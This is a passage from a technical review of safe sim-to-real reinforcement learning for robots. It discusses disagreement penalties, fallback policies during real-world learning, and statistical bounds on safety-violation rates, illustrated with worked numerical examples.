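| 2 | 0.45 | 5.81 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 5.56 |
| 3.6 | 0 | 5.4 |
| above 3.6 | no policy fits the budget | |

Only $\lambda = 3.6$ makes the policy exactly safe. At that weight the penalty on $a_2$ is 0.9, which equals $\gamma L_C D_W$. Training with a budget of 4.5 and no penalty would have had the same effect.

When $\lambda$ is above 3.6, the outcome depends on the solver. A solver that minimizes the penalized cost when no action can meet the budget still chooses $a_2$ up to $\lambda = 90$. Above 90, it switches to the unsafe action $a_1$, which then has the lower penalized cost because its variance is smaller.

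The example also shows that the variance doesn't measure the simulator's error. All the simulators in it are identical, so the variance comes entirely from the randomness of the transition, and it would be 0.25 for $a_2$ however wrong the simulator was. If the error is $\varepsilon$ instead of 0.1, the right weight $\lambda$ is $36\,\varepsilon$, so an engineer has to know the error to choose $\lambda$.

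As and colleagues built the example to show how domain randomization fails, not to test their own method, and it is a harsh test of that method. Robot simulators are nearly deterministic, so most of the variance there does come from differences in parameters.

### Where simulators disagree

The method works when the simulators disagree most where they are most wrong. As and colleagues mapped this disagreement, $v$, for a cart that swings up a pole. It grew with the size of the action and was highest near the upright position, where a small push can tip the pole either way. In a simulated quadruped run, it spiked when the robot stumbled or flipped. Simulators are probably unreliable in both situations.

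SPiDR's success on the real race car is more surprising, because cars in its training simulator cannot skid. The throttle probably explains it. If simulators differ in throttle strength, their predictions of the next speed spread out in proportion to the throttle command, so the variance grows with the square of the command. The penalty therefore discourages hard acceleration, which would explain why SPiDR's policies drive more slowly. If the danger had been greatest at low speed, the same penalty could have pushed the policy toward danger.

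When all the simulators omit the same physics, they can also agree on a wrong prediction, leaving no disagreement to penalize. Suppose the joint with the unmodeled spring is at rest 0.5 radians from its neutral position with the motor off. Simulators that differ only in inertia and damping all predict that it stays there, so $v$ is zero. With an inertia of 1 kg·m² and a stiffness of 25 N·m per radian, the real joint accelerates at 12.5 radians per second squared. No value of $\lambda$ helps in this state, and the minimum-spread assumption of Theorem C.8 fails.

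### Choosing $\lambda$, and whether that is "zero-shot"

As and colleagues call the transfer zero-shot, meaning that the policy is safe on the real robot without any earlier contact with it. In their recipe for $\lambda$, the engineer measures the typical size of $v$ in simulation, picks a range of weights that makes $\lambda v$ about as large as the highest cost per step, and tries the largest weight on the real robot. If the robot is safe, the engineer lowers the weight and tries again until the measured cost is close to the budget.

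The label fits the first deployment if the starting weight was large enough, but not the final policy, whose $\lambda$ was chosen using real trials. As and colleagues describe the later trials as improving performance while safety holds throughout. But each lower weight produces a new policy that has never run on the robot, and the search deliberately moves toward the cost budget. The search also stops based on a few noisy trials. If a policy's true expected cost equals the budget, its measured average will be below the budget about half the time.

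Starting with a large weight can also be unsafe. In the three-state example, a weight above 90 selects the wrong action. On a robot, a very large $\lambda$ makes the actual cost a small part of the total, so the policy mostly avoids disagreement. A robot that stands still with one joint past its soft limit causes no disagreement but incurs a cost of 1 at every step.

Useful weights differ a great deal between tasks:

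- On the real race car, As and colleagues tried 45, 55, 60 and 65, and 45 met the constraint while still reaching the goal well.
- On a simulated cart that balances a pole, they tried nine weights from 0 to 0.95 and widened the range of motor strengths in steps. A weight of 0.6 kept the cost within budget at every width, at some loss of return.
- On the same balancing task with a different learning algorithm, they tried 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 1. The policy kept to the budget at the high end with a minor loss of return.

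The second result is the most encouraging because the same penalty weight still worked when the randomization range changed. But that change is mild compared with switching to a new robot.

In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026), an outside group, later tuned SPiDR on three simulated tasks of their own: a speed-limited runner, navigation around hazards, and a walk across a frozen lake on a 4 × 4 grid. Each task had an optimistic simulator for training and a different one that stood in for reality. The group computed the starting weight that makes the average penalty about 1, then tried lower weights, running each candidate on three versions of the stand-in for reality.

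| Task | Weight that makes the penalty about 1 | Weights tried | Weight kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | 7 | 7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.03, 0 | 0.1 |
| Navigation | 0.66 | 0.1, 0.03, 0.01, 0 | 0.1 |
| Frozen lake | 120 | 10, 5, 3, 1 | 5 |

The kept weights are about 7 to 70 times smaller than the recipe's starting point, so on hardware the search could take many trials. On the frozen lake, the starting weight failed because no policy could meet the penalized budget, so training only lowered the penalized cost and never optimized the reward. Tangri and Calliess added a rule that excludes such weights.

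With the tuned weights, SPiDR stayed safe on all three tasks over 20 training runs, but earned less reward than the method Tangri and Calliess propose. They had an interest in their own method doing better, although they gave SPiDR a tuning procedure that their method did not use. They also object that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure, not to the particular policy it produces. They propose testing each policy before deployment instead.

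### Penalty or smaller budget

In the three-state example, a smaller budget works as well as the penalty and is simpler. On the real race car, smaller budgets were not enough. The advantage of a penalty is that it can vary with the situation.

Suppose a delivery robot has a safety cost budget of 25. A corridor that the simulator models well costs 20, both in simulation and in reality. A ramp that it models badly costs 5 in simulation and 15 in reality. Slowing down in the corridor loses 1 point of return per unit of cost saved, and a detour around the ramp loses 6 points and avoids all of the ramp's cost.

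| Training | What the policy does | Return given up | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 25 | Full speed, over the ramp | 0 | 35 |
| Budget 15 | Slows down in the corridor | 10 | 25 |
| Budget 25, with a penalty of 10 on the ramp | Takes the detour | 6 | 20 |

With the smaller budget, the detour gives up 6 points to save only 5 units of simulated cost, so training instead slows the robot down in the corridor, where there was no safety problem. With the penalty, the detour saves 15 units, and the policy is safer and faster than with the smaller budget. This works because the penalty falls mainly on the ramp, where the simulators disagree more. If they disagreed equally about the ramp and the corridor, the penalty would have the same effect as a smaller budget.

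Any penalty can still rule out behavior that is safe on the real robot but uncertain in simulation, and Theorem 4.2 does not limit the resulting loss of return. The loss was modest in the simulated tests, where As and colleagues found SPiDR's return competitive with the best achievable under the test physics on four of the six tasks, including the race car.

### Learning on the robot from a cautious start

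SPiDR stays equally pessimistic however long the robot runs, because the disagreement it penalizes comes from the randomization ranges. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), uses a cautious policy trained in simulation as the starting point for learning on the real robot. Its method, SOOPER, keeps the cautious policy as a fallback while a second policy learns to do better.

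Before each action, the program adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come, assuming that the robot takes the proposed action now and follows the cautious policy from then on:

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t) < d.$$

The robot takes the proposed action if the cost so far plus the discounted estimate is below the budget. Otherwise the cautious policy acts. With a budget of 25 and a cost so far of 10, the new policy may act if the estimate is 12, but the cautious policy takes over if it is 16.

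The estimate $Q$ uses the idea behind SPiDR, a cost plus a weight times the disagreement between models. But these models are neural networks fitted to data from the real robot, so their disagreement shrinks as the data accumulate. The estimate then falls, and the new policy is restricted less. In simulated tests, the program used the cautious policy less often as learning went on.

The second policy trains in the learned models, where an episode ends whenever the rule would have switched to the cautious policy. The final reward is a low estimate of what the cautious policy would have earned from that point, so the second policy can improve only by finding better behavior that doesn't trigger the rule. Versions trained without these early endings kept incurring high costs on two tasks.

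Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every learning episode. They also prove that the total return lost while learning is at most of order $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of episodes and $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. The average loss per episode is therefore guaranteed to shrink to zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than the seventh root of $N$.

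The safety proof assumes that the cautious policy is already safe on the real robot and that, from every state, it incurs no more safety cost than the best safe policy would. The second assumption is strong, because the cautious policy may have to take over in the middle of a fast turn it would never have started itself. If a cautious policy from SPiDR exceeds its safety budget on the robot, the proof no longer applies, so the guarantee still depends on whether the penalty was large enough.

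Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks with altered physics, using cautious policies trained with SPiDR, and it never exceeded the budget during learning. It also stayed safe when they added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, although the cautious policies had trained without these errors. On a real remote-controlled race car with 60 control steps per second, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of its simulation-trained starting policy and kept the measured cost within budget throughout all five repetitions. It was also safe in another hardware test, which started from a policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps of real driving.

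The quality of the fallback affects learning speed as well as safety. When Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal in a navigation task, a hand-written fallback that only braked also kept the robot within budget, but the robot learned more slowly than with the cautious policy. The proofs cover expected cost, so a single episode can still end in a collision. They also assume that the robot is reset after each episode. Wendl and colleagues list stricter constraints on particular states and learning without resets as open problems.

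*SLowRL* (2026) also uses real data. It fine-tunes simulation-trained policies for jumping and trotting directly on a Unitree Go2, while a recovery policy intervenes to enforce the safety limits. It changes the network only through a low-rank update, which has far fewer parameters than the full set of weights. This took 46.5 percent less time than ordinary fine-tuning, with almost no safety violations. The simplest possible update was enough for the policy to regain its simulation performance on the robot.

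*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) gives the policy an estimate of the environment it is in, summarized as a short vector of numbers, and refines that estimate with real data. Its safety theorem resembles Lemma 4.1. The cost of the deployed policy is at most

$$d + L_c\,\epsilon(N_{\text{real}}),$$

where $\epsilon(N_{\text{real}})$ is the expected error of the estimate after $N_{\text{real}}$ real samples. Here more data reduces the possible excess, whereas SPiDR covers it with a fixed penalty. The bound counts only errors in the vector, so it offers little protection against a skid or a spring that no value of the vector can describe. Until the estimate is accurate, the robot is also running with a limit that it may exceed.

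## Can the violation rate be bounded before deployment?

Engineers can bound a finished policy's violation rate by running it in new simulated environments and counting violations. This works however they trained the policy and takes only a few hundred runs. But the bound applies to robots and floors that vary the way the test environments do, and the robot they are about to deploy may not be among them.

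### Randomization as a test

Engineers mostly use domain randomization for training. *ROBOGATE* (2026), which describes a system for finding robot failures, notes that this makes policies more robust but does not evaluate them systematically across the randomized parameters. Engineers can also use the same random draws for that evaluation.

Suppose the engineers freeze the policy, draw $N$ new environments independently from $\mu$, run one episode in each, and see no violations. If the true violation rate (the share of such episodes that break the limit) were $\varepsilon$ or more, a clean result would have a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. This probability is no larger than a chosen $\delta$ once

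$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\!\big(1/(1-\varepsilon)\big)}.$$

If a policy completes $N \ge \ln\delta / \ln(1-\varepsilon)$ independently drawn episodes without a violation, engineers can say with confidence $1-\delta$ that its violation rate is below $\varepsilon$. Bounding the rate at 1 percent with 95 percent confidence takes 299 episodes. Raising the confidence to 99 percent takes 459, and lowering the bound to 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence takes 2,995. The required number doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of randomized parameters.

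A test can also allow for violations, but it then needs more draws. With one violation, the 1 percent bound needs 473 draws instead of 299. Cha and colleagues saw 120 failures among 2,048 simulated humanoids with parameters from the training ranges, which puts the failure rate below 7 percent at 95 percent confidence.

The draws must be independent. If a policy runs 300 clean episodes, ten in each of 30 environments, it has been tested on only 30 combinations of friction, mass and motor strength. A policy that always failed in 9 percent of environments would still pass this test about 6 percent of the time. *ROBOGATE* concentrates its samples near the boundary between success and failure, which should find failures sooner, but the share of failures in such a sample is not the violation rate under $\mu$.

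Repeated testing also weakens the guarantee. If engineers test 20 bad policies at 95 percent confidence and deploy the first that passes, the chance of deploying a bad one can reach 64 percent. Tangri and Calliess avoid this by dividing one total error probability among an unlimited series of tests. The first test gets half, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on, with the shares adding up to 1. If the total is 5 percent, the zero-violation test for a 1 percent rate needs 368 draws without a violation for the first policy, 477 for the second and 766 for the tenth.

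### Ten clean trials on a robot

The same formula applies to hardware trials. After ten trials without a violation, the violation rate could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/10}$, or about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. SPiDR's ten Go1 trials without a fall are therefore consistent with a fall rate of one in four. Kordos and colleagues made five clean runs on each course, so the rate there could be as high as 45 percent.

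Showing a violation rate below 1 percent on hardware would take 299 trials without a violation, or about 25 hours at five minutes each. The result would apply only to the robot and conditions tested in the laboratory.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) reduces the number of real trials needed by combining them with many simulated ones. It builds on prediction-powered inference, which averages the simulated results and corrects that average by the average difference between simulated and real results in a small set of matched trials. The confidence interval is valid even if the simulator is wrong, and it is narrow if the simulator predicts individual outcomes well.

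This helps less with rare violations. The real violation rate is at most the simulated rate plus the share of trials in which the robot breaks the limit although the simulator predicted it wouldn't. Even if ten matched trials include no such case, that share could be as high as 26 percent.

### Bounds without a separate test

In some design problems, engineers can use the scenario approach to get a bound from the same environments they used to choose the design. They draw $N$ environments, find the best design that meets the constraint in all of them, and bound the chance that this design will violate the constraint in a new environment. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn, 2026) applies this approach to controllers that predict a system's behavior from recorded data.

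For the wheeled robot that must stop within 1 m, the engineers draw 299 friction values and choose the highest speed from which the robot stops in time on all 299 floors. Only the most slippery floor affects this choice, so a new floor causes a violation only if it is more slippery than all the others. The chance of that is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. This bound requires the same number of floors as a separate test would, because the engineers chose only one quantity, the speed.

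For a design with $n$ adjustable numbers, let $V$ be the probability that a new environment breaks the constraint. If the problem is convex, meaning roughly that any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable, then

$$\Pr[V > \varepsilon] \;\le\; \sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

With $n = 1$, the right side is again $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Zieglmeier and colleagues give a simpler sufficient condition, $N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\big(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + n\big)$. By this condition, with ten adjustable numbers, 2,600 environments are enough for the 1 percent bound at 95 percent confidence.

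Convexity limits how many of the sampled environments can determine the design. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019) explains that at most $n$ of them can, and that only this step of the proof needs convexity. *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) shows that a non-convex objective can remove any fixed limit, even when the constraints are convex.

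Counting the environments that affect the final design is also harder. Suppose a robot can take a left or a right corridor, and in one sampled environment a spill makes the left one unsafe. The robot goes right and stays well within its limit in every sample. The environment with the spill doesn't constrain the robot there, but without that environment the robot would have gone left. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) describes the general difficulty that constraints can be slack at the final design and still have determined it.

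Neural policies are non-convex in their weights, so the convex formula does not apply to them. Even if it did, a network with 100,000 weights would need about 20 million environments. A separate test needs 299 because the policy is fixed before the test begins.

### Guarantees for each environment

The 299-draw test bounds the share of episodes with a violation. Engineers who need a limit on expected cost in each environment have to estimate that cost from a finite number of episodes, which adds estimation error to the error from sampling a finite number of environments. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) account for both in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*.

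In one of their examples, a drone has to reach a target without hitting obstacles, in wind that changes from day to day. They sample 600 sets of conditions and use half to train a policy. In each of the other 300, they run the policy many times, estimate a range for every transition probability, and compute the lowest success probability consistent with those ranges. Each lower limit is correct with at least 99.99 percent probability.

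The lowest of the 300 estimates of the drone's chance of success was 71 percent. With 99 percent confidence, the drone's chance of success is below 71 percent in at most 2.7 percent of new conditions. If the success probabilities had been known exactly, the zero-violation formula would have given 1.5 percent. The bound is higher because it allows for a few of the estimates being wrong. On five of the six benchmarks, the bound was 2.7 percent, while the measured share of such conditions was between 0.2 and 0.5 percent. The sixth had half as many test environments and a bound of 5.5 percent.

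Such a certificate describes a policy but does not make it safe, since a drone that fails 29 percent of the time in some weather may be unacceptable. Schnitzer and colleagues also let the user discard the worst results to claim a higher success probability, but a larger share of environments may then fall below it. Discarding the ten worst of the 300 environments raises the bound on that share to 7.5 percent.

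### Training on the failures

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) uses the failures found in testing to train the policy further. It first trains the policy on a small set of scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a sequence of random disturbances. It then tests the policy on new scenarios, adds to the training set any that cause a failure, and trains again. It stops when a test finds no failures.

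The testing half uses statistical model checking, which estimates from random simulations whether a system meets a specification. The training half uses an evolution strategy, which runs whole episodes with random noise added to the network's weights and with the same noise subtracted, then moves the weights toward the better version.

Curcio and colleagues tested for a failure probability of at most 1 percent at 99 percent confidence, and a policy had to pass well over 1,000 scenarios in a row. This leaves a margin for repeated tests, because a policy that fails in 1 percent of scenarios has about a 0.004 percent chance of passing 1,000 in a row. Even over 100 rounds of testing, the chance of accepting such a policy would be less than 1 percent.

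They also ran the test on 25 published policies trained with standard algorithms to control simulated walking and hopping robots. For 19 of them, the test did not establish that the policy reliably avoids unsafe states such as falling.

In August 2026, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, extended the method so that it also finds out how large a set of starting states the policy can handle. It works as follows:

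1. Use an approximate linear model of the robot to compute a simple controller and an ellipsoid of starting states from which that controller is safe.
2. Train a neural policy on scenarios that start inside the ellipsoid.
3. Test it on new scenarios, and retrain on any failures until it passes.
4. Stretch the ellipsoid along one axis and repeat the training and testing. If no policy passes, go back to the last one that did and stop stretching that axis.
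5. Finish when no axis can grow any further.

The result is a policy and the region in which it passed. On a cart balancing a pole, this region was 6.14 times as large as the one computed in the first step. On a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), it was 224 times as large. The quadrotor's state has twelve dimensions and the cart's has four, so if these figures are ratios of volume, both regions grew by about 57 percent per dimension.

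The group compared the method with four versions of soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, all trained with domain randomization. The table gives the share of test scenarios with a violation.

| Training method | Cart, original region | Cart, enlarged region | Quadrotor, original region | Quadrotor, enlarged region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy with testing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
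| Soft actor-critic | 13.66% | 20.20% | 8.58% | 18.69% |
| With a Lagrange multiplier | 2.55% | 7.06% | 47.62% | 54.05% |
| With a stability reward | 2.57% | 7.20% | 5.26% | 14.95% |
| As a correction to the linear controller | 4.97% | 8.35% | 14.60% | 40.65% |

The zeros mean the test found no violations, so the true rate is probably below 1 percent. The comparison favors the new method because it used up to 1,000 processor cores for 14 hours on the quadrotor. The other policies trained for about 10 hours on a single core, without using their own failures. Still, the results show that randomized training, even with a cost constraint, can leave violation rates high enough to detect in a few hundred test episodes.

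The group ran only the verified policies and the linear controller on hardware. When a large fan blew at the quadrotor, the linear controller failed and the neural policies completed the course.

The certificate covers starting states and, in one version of the method, small random errors in sensors and motors. It doesn't cover changes in mass or friction, because the scenarios don't vary them. If engineers also drew $\xi$ from $\mu$ for each scenario, the certificate would cover the randomized physics too.

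### Verified policies that crashed

Two months later, much of the same group tested how small a verified network can be. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) trained networks with as few as two neurons per layer. Some produced the motor commands on their own, and others added a correction to the output of a fixed linear controller.

In simulation, policies with and without the linear controller did about equally well on the cart, but those with it did better on the quadrotor. All ten passed the test, compared with seven of ten without it, and on average they had larger verified regions and higher guaranteed returns. But on the real quadrotor, the best of them crashed at both control rates, 50 and 100 commands per second. The best policies without the linear controller completed the course.

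If the real flights had been typical draws from the test distribution, the probability of two crashes in a row would have been about 1 in 10,000. Cao and colleagues attribute the crashes to the linear controller, which relies on an approximate model and performs much worse when the real drone differs from that model. In the manufacturer's more detailed simulator, where the mismatch was small, the policies with the linear controller had again done better. They conclude that the guarantees are valid in the real world only to the extent that the simulation is accurate.

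The crashes also weaken the August paper's claim that the size of the verified region indicates, before deployment, how good a policy is. That paper compared early and late stages of the same training, and the late ones had larger regions and did better. But in a comparison of two kinds of policy, the one with the larger region crashed.

### When deployment differs from the test distribution

A bound from simulated tests can still apply if deployment conditions differ moderately from $\mu$. Let $\nu$ be the distribution of conditions in deployment, and suppose that no condition is more than $\kappa$ times as likely under $\nu$ as under $\mu$. Then

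$$\Pr_{\nu}[\text{violation}] \;\le\; \kappa\,\Pr_{\mu}[\text{violation}] \;\le\; \kappa\,\varepsilon,$$

because each environment's contribution to the violation rate can grow by a factor of at most $\kappa$. It is the same cap on weights that gave the CVaR in the example with ten floors.

Suppose the test draws friction uniformly from 0.2 to 0.8, and friction on a customer's wet warehouse floors is uniform between 0.2 and 0.3. That band is a sixth of the test range, so $\kappa = 6$, and a 1 percent bound becomes 6 percent. Restoring the 1 percent bound takes 1,796 clean draws instead of 299. Widening the test range to between 0.1 and 1.2 would raise $\kappa$ to 11, so a wider $\mu$ weakens the guarantee for any particular customer.

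The factor multiplies across parameters, so if deployment also covers only a sixth of the range for payload, motor strength, joint friction and delay, $\kappa$ is $6^5 = 7{,}776$ and the bound is too loose to be useful.

Engineers can avoid much of this loss by testing parts of the range separately. For example, they could divide friction into ten bands and allow each band a tenth of the 5 percent error probability. Each band then needs 528 clean draws, or 5,280 in total, and the 1 percent bound holds in all ten at once. A warehouse whose floors vary evenly within one band then has a bound of 1 percent, instead of the 10 percent that a single test of the whole range would give. But the number of combinations of bands grows quickly as parameters are added.

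In the extreme case of a single robot on a single floor, friction and mass are fixed. Any exact combination has zero probability under a continuous $\mu$, so $\kappa$ is infinite. The violation rate under $\mu$ can be below 1 percent even if one robot in 200 violates its limit every time, and the test cannot rule out that this is the robot in the customer's warehouse. Physics missing from the simulator, such as a skid, also has zero probability under $\mu$, so $\kappa$ is again infinite and no number of simulated tests gives a bound.

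### Bounds from real data

Guarantees that cover physics missing from the simulator need data from the real robot. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) models a four-legged robot as a simple vehicle that drives forward and turns. The robot was given random commands, and the error was recorded as the distance between its actual and predicted positions after a tenth of a second. By the scenario approach with one decision variable, a new error is no larger than the largest of $N$ recorded errors with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, at confidence $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$.

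They then tested the controller in the simulator with random disturbances of up to that size. The controller steered the real robot through randomized obstacle courses without further tuning.

The argument has two gaps. First, the bound applies to one step, and a 10-second run has 100 steps. If the error exceeds the recorded maximum in 1 percent of steps, independently, it does so at least once in 63 percent of runs. Second, the simulated disturbances are random in direction and tend to cancel, whereas real errors may not. Over 100 steps, random errors of up to 1 cm along one axis typically add up to about 6 cm, while a steady drift of 1 cm per step adds up to a meter. Feedback corrects part of either error, but the simulated test never includes the steady drift.

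Tangri and Calliess base their guarantee on episodes recorded while a safe policy runs on the robot, not on simulated tests. They use these episodes to estimate the safety cost of running a new policy on the same robot. They weight each recorded action by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the old policy brakes hard 20 percent of the time and the new one would do so 50 percent of the time, a recorded hard stop has a weight of 2.5 and a gentle one a weight of 0.625. The weighted costs have the same expected value as the new policy's costs, even though that policy has never run. If an upper confidence limit on that expected value is within the budget, the engineers deploy the new policy.

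The guarantee holds however inaccurate the simulator is, because the data reflects real physics. A poor simulator produces candidate policies that need more data to pass or never pass. But the weights multiply at each step, so ten hard stops in a row would have a weight of about 9,500, and a few episodes could dominate the estimate. Tangri and Calliess therefore cap the weights and train new policies to stay close to the old one. If the cap takes effect, the cost estimate is too low and the policy looks safer than it is, so they provide a statistic that shows when this happens.

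The method also requires a safe starting policy that sometimes takes the actions the new policy tends to take. For example, if a robot never brakes hard under the starting policy, its data provide no evidence about what happens when it brakes hard under the new one.
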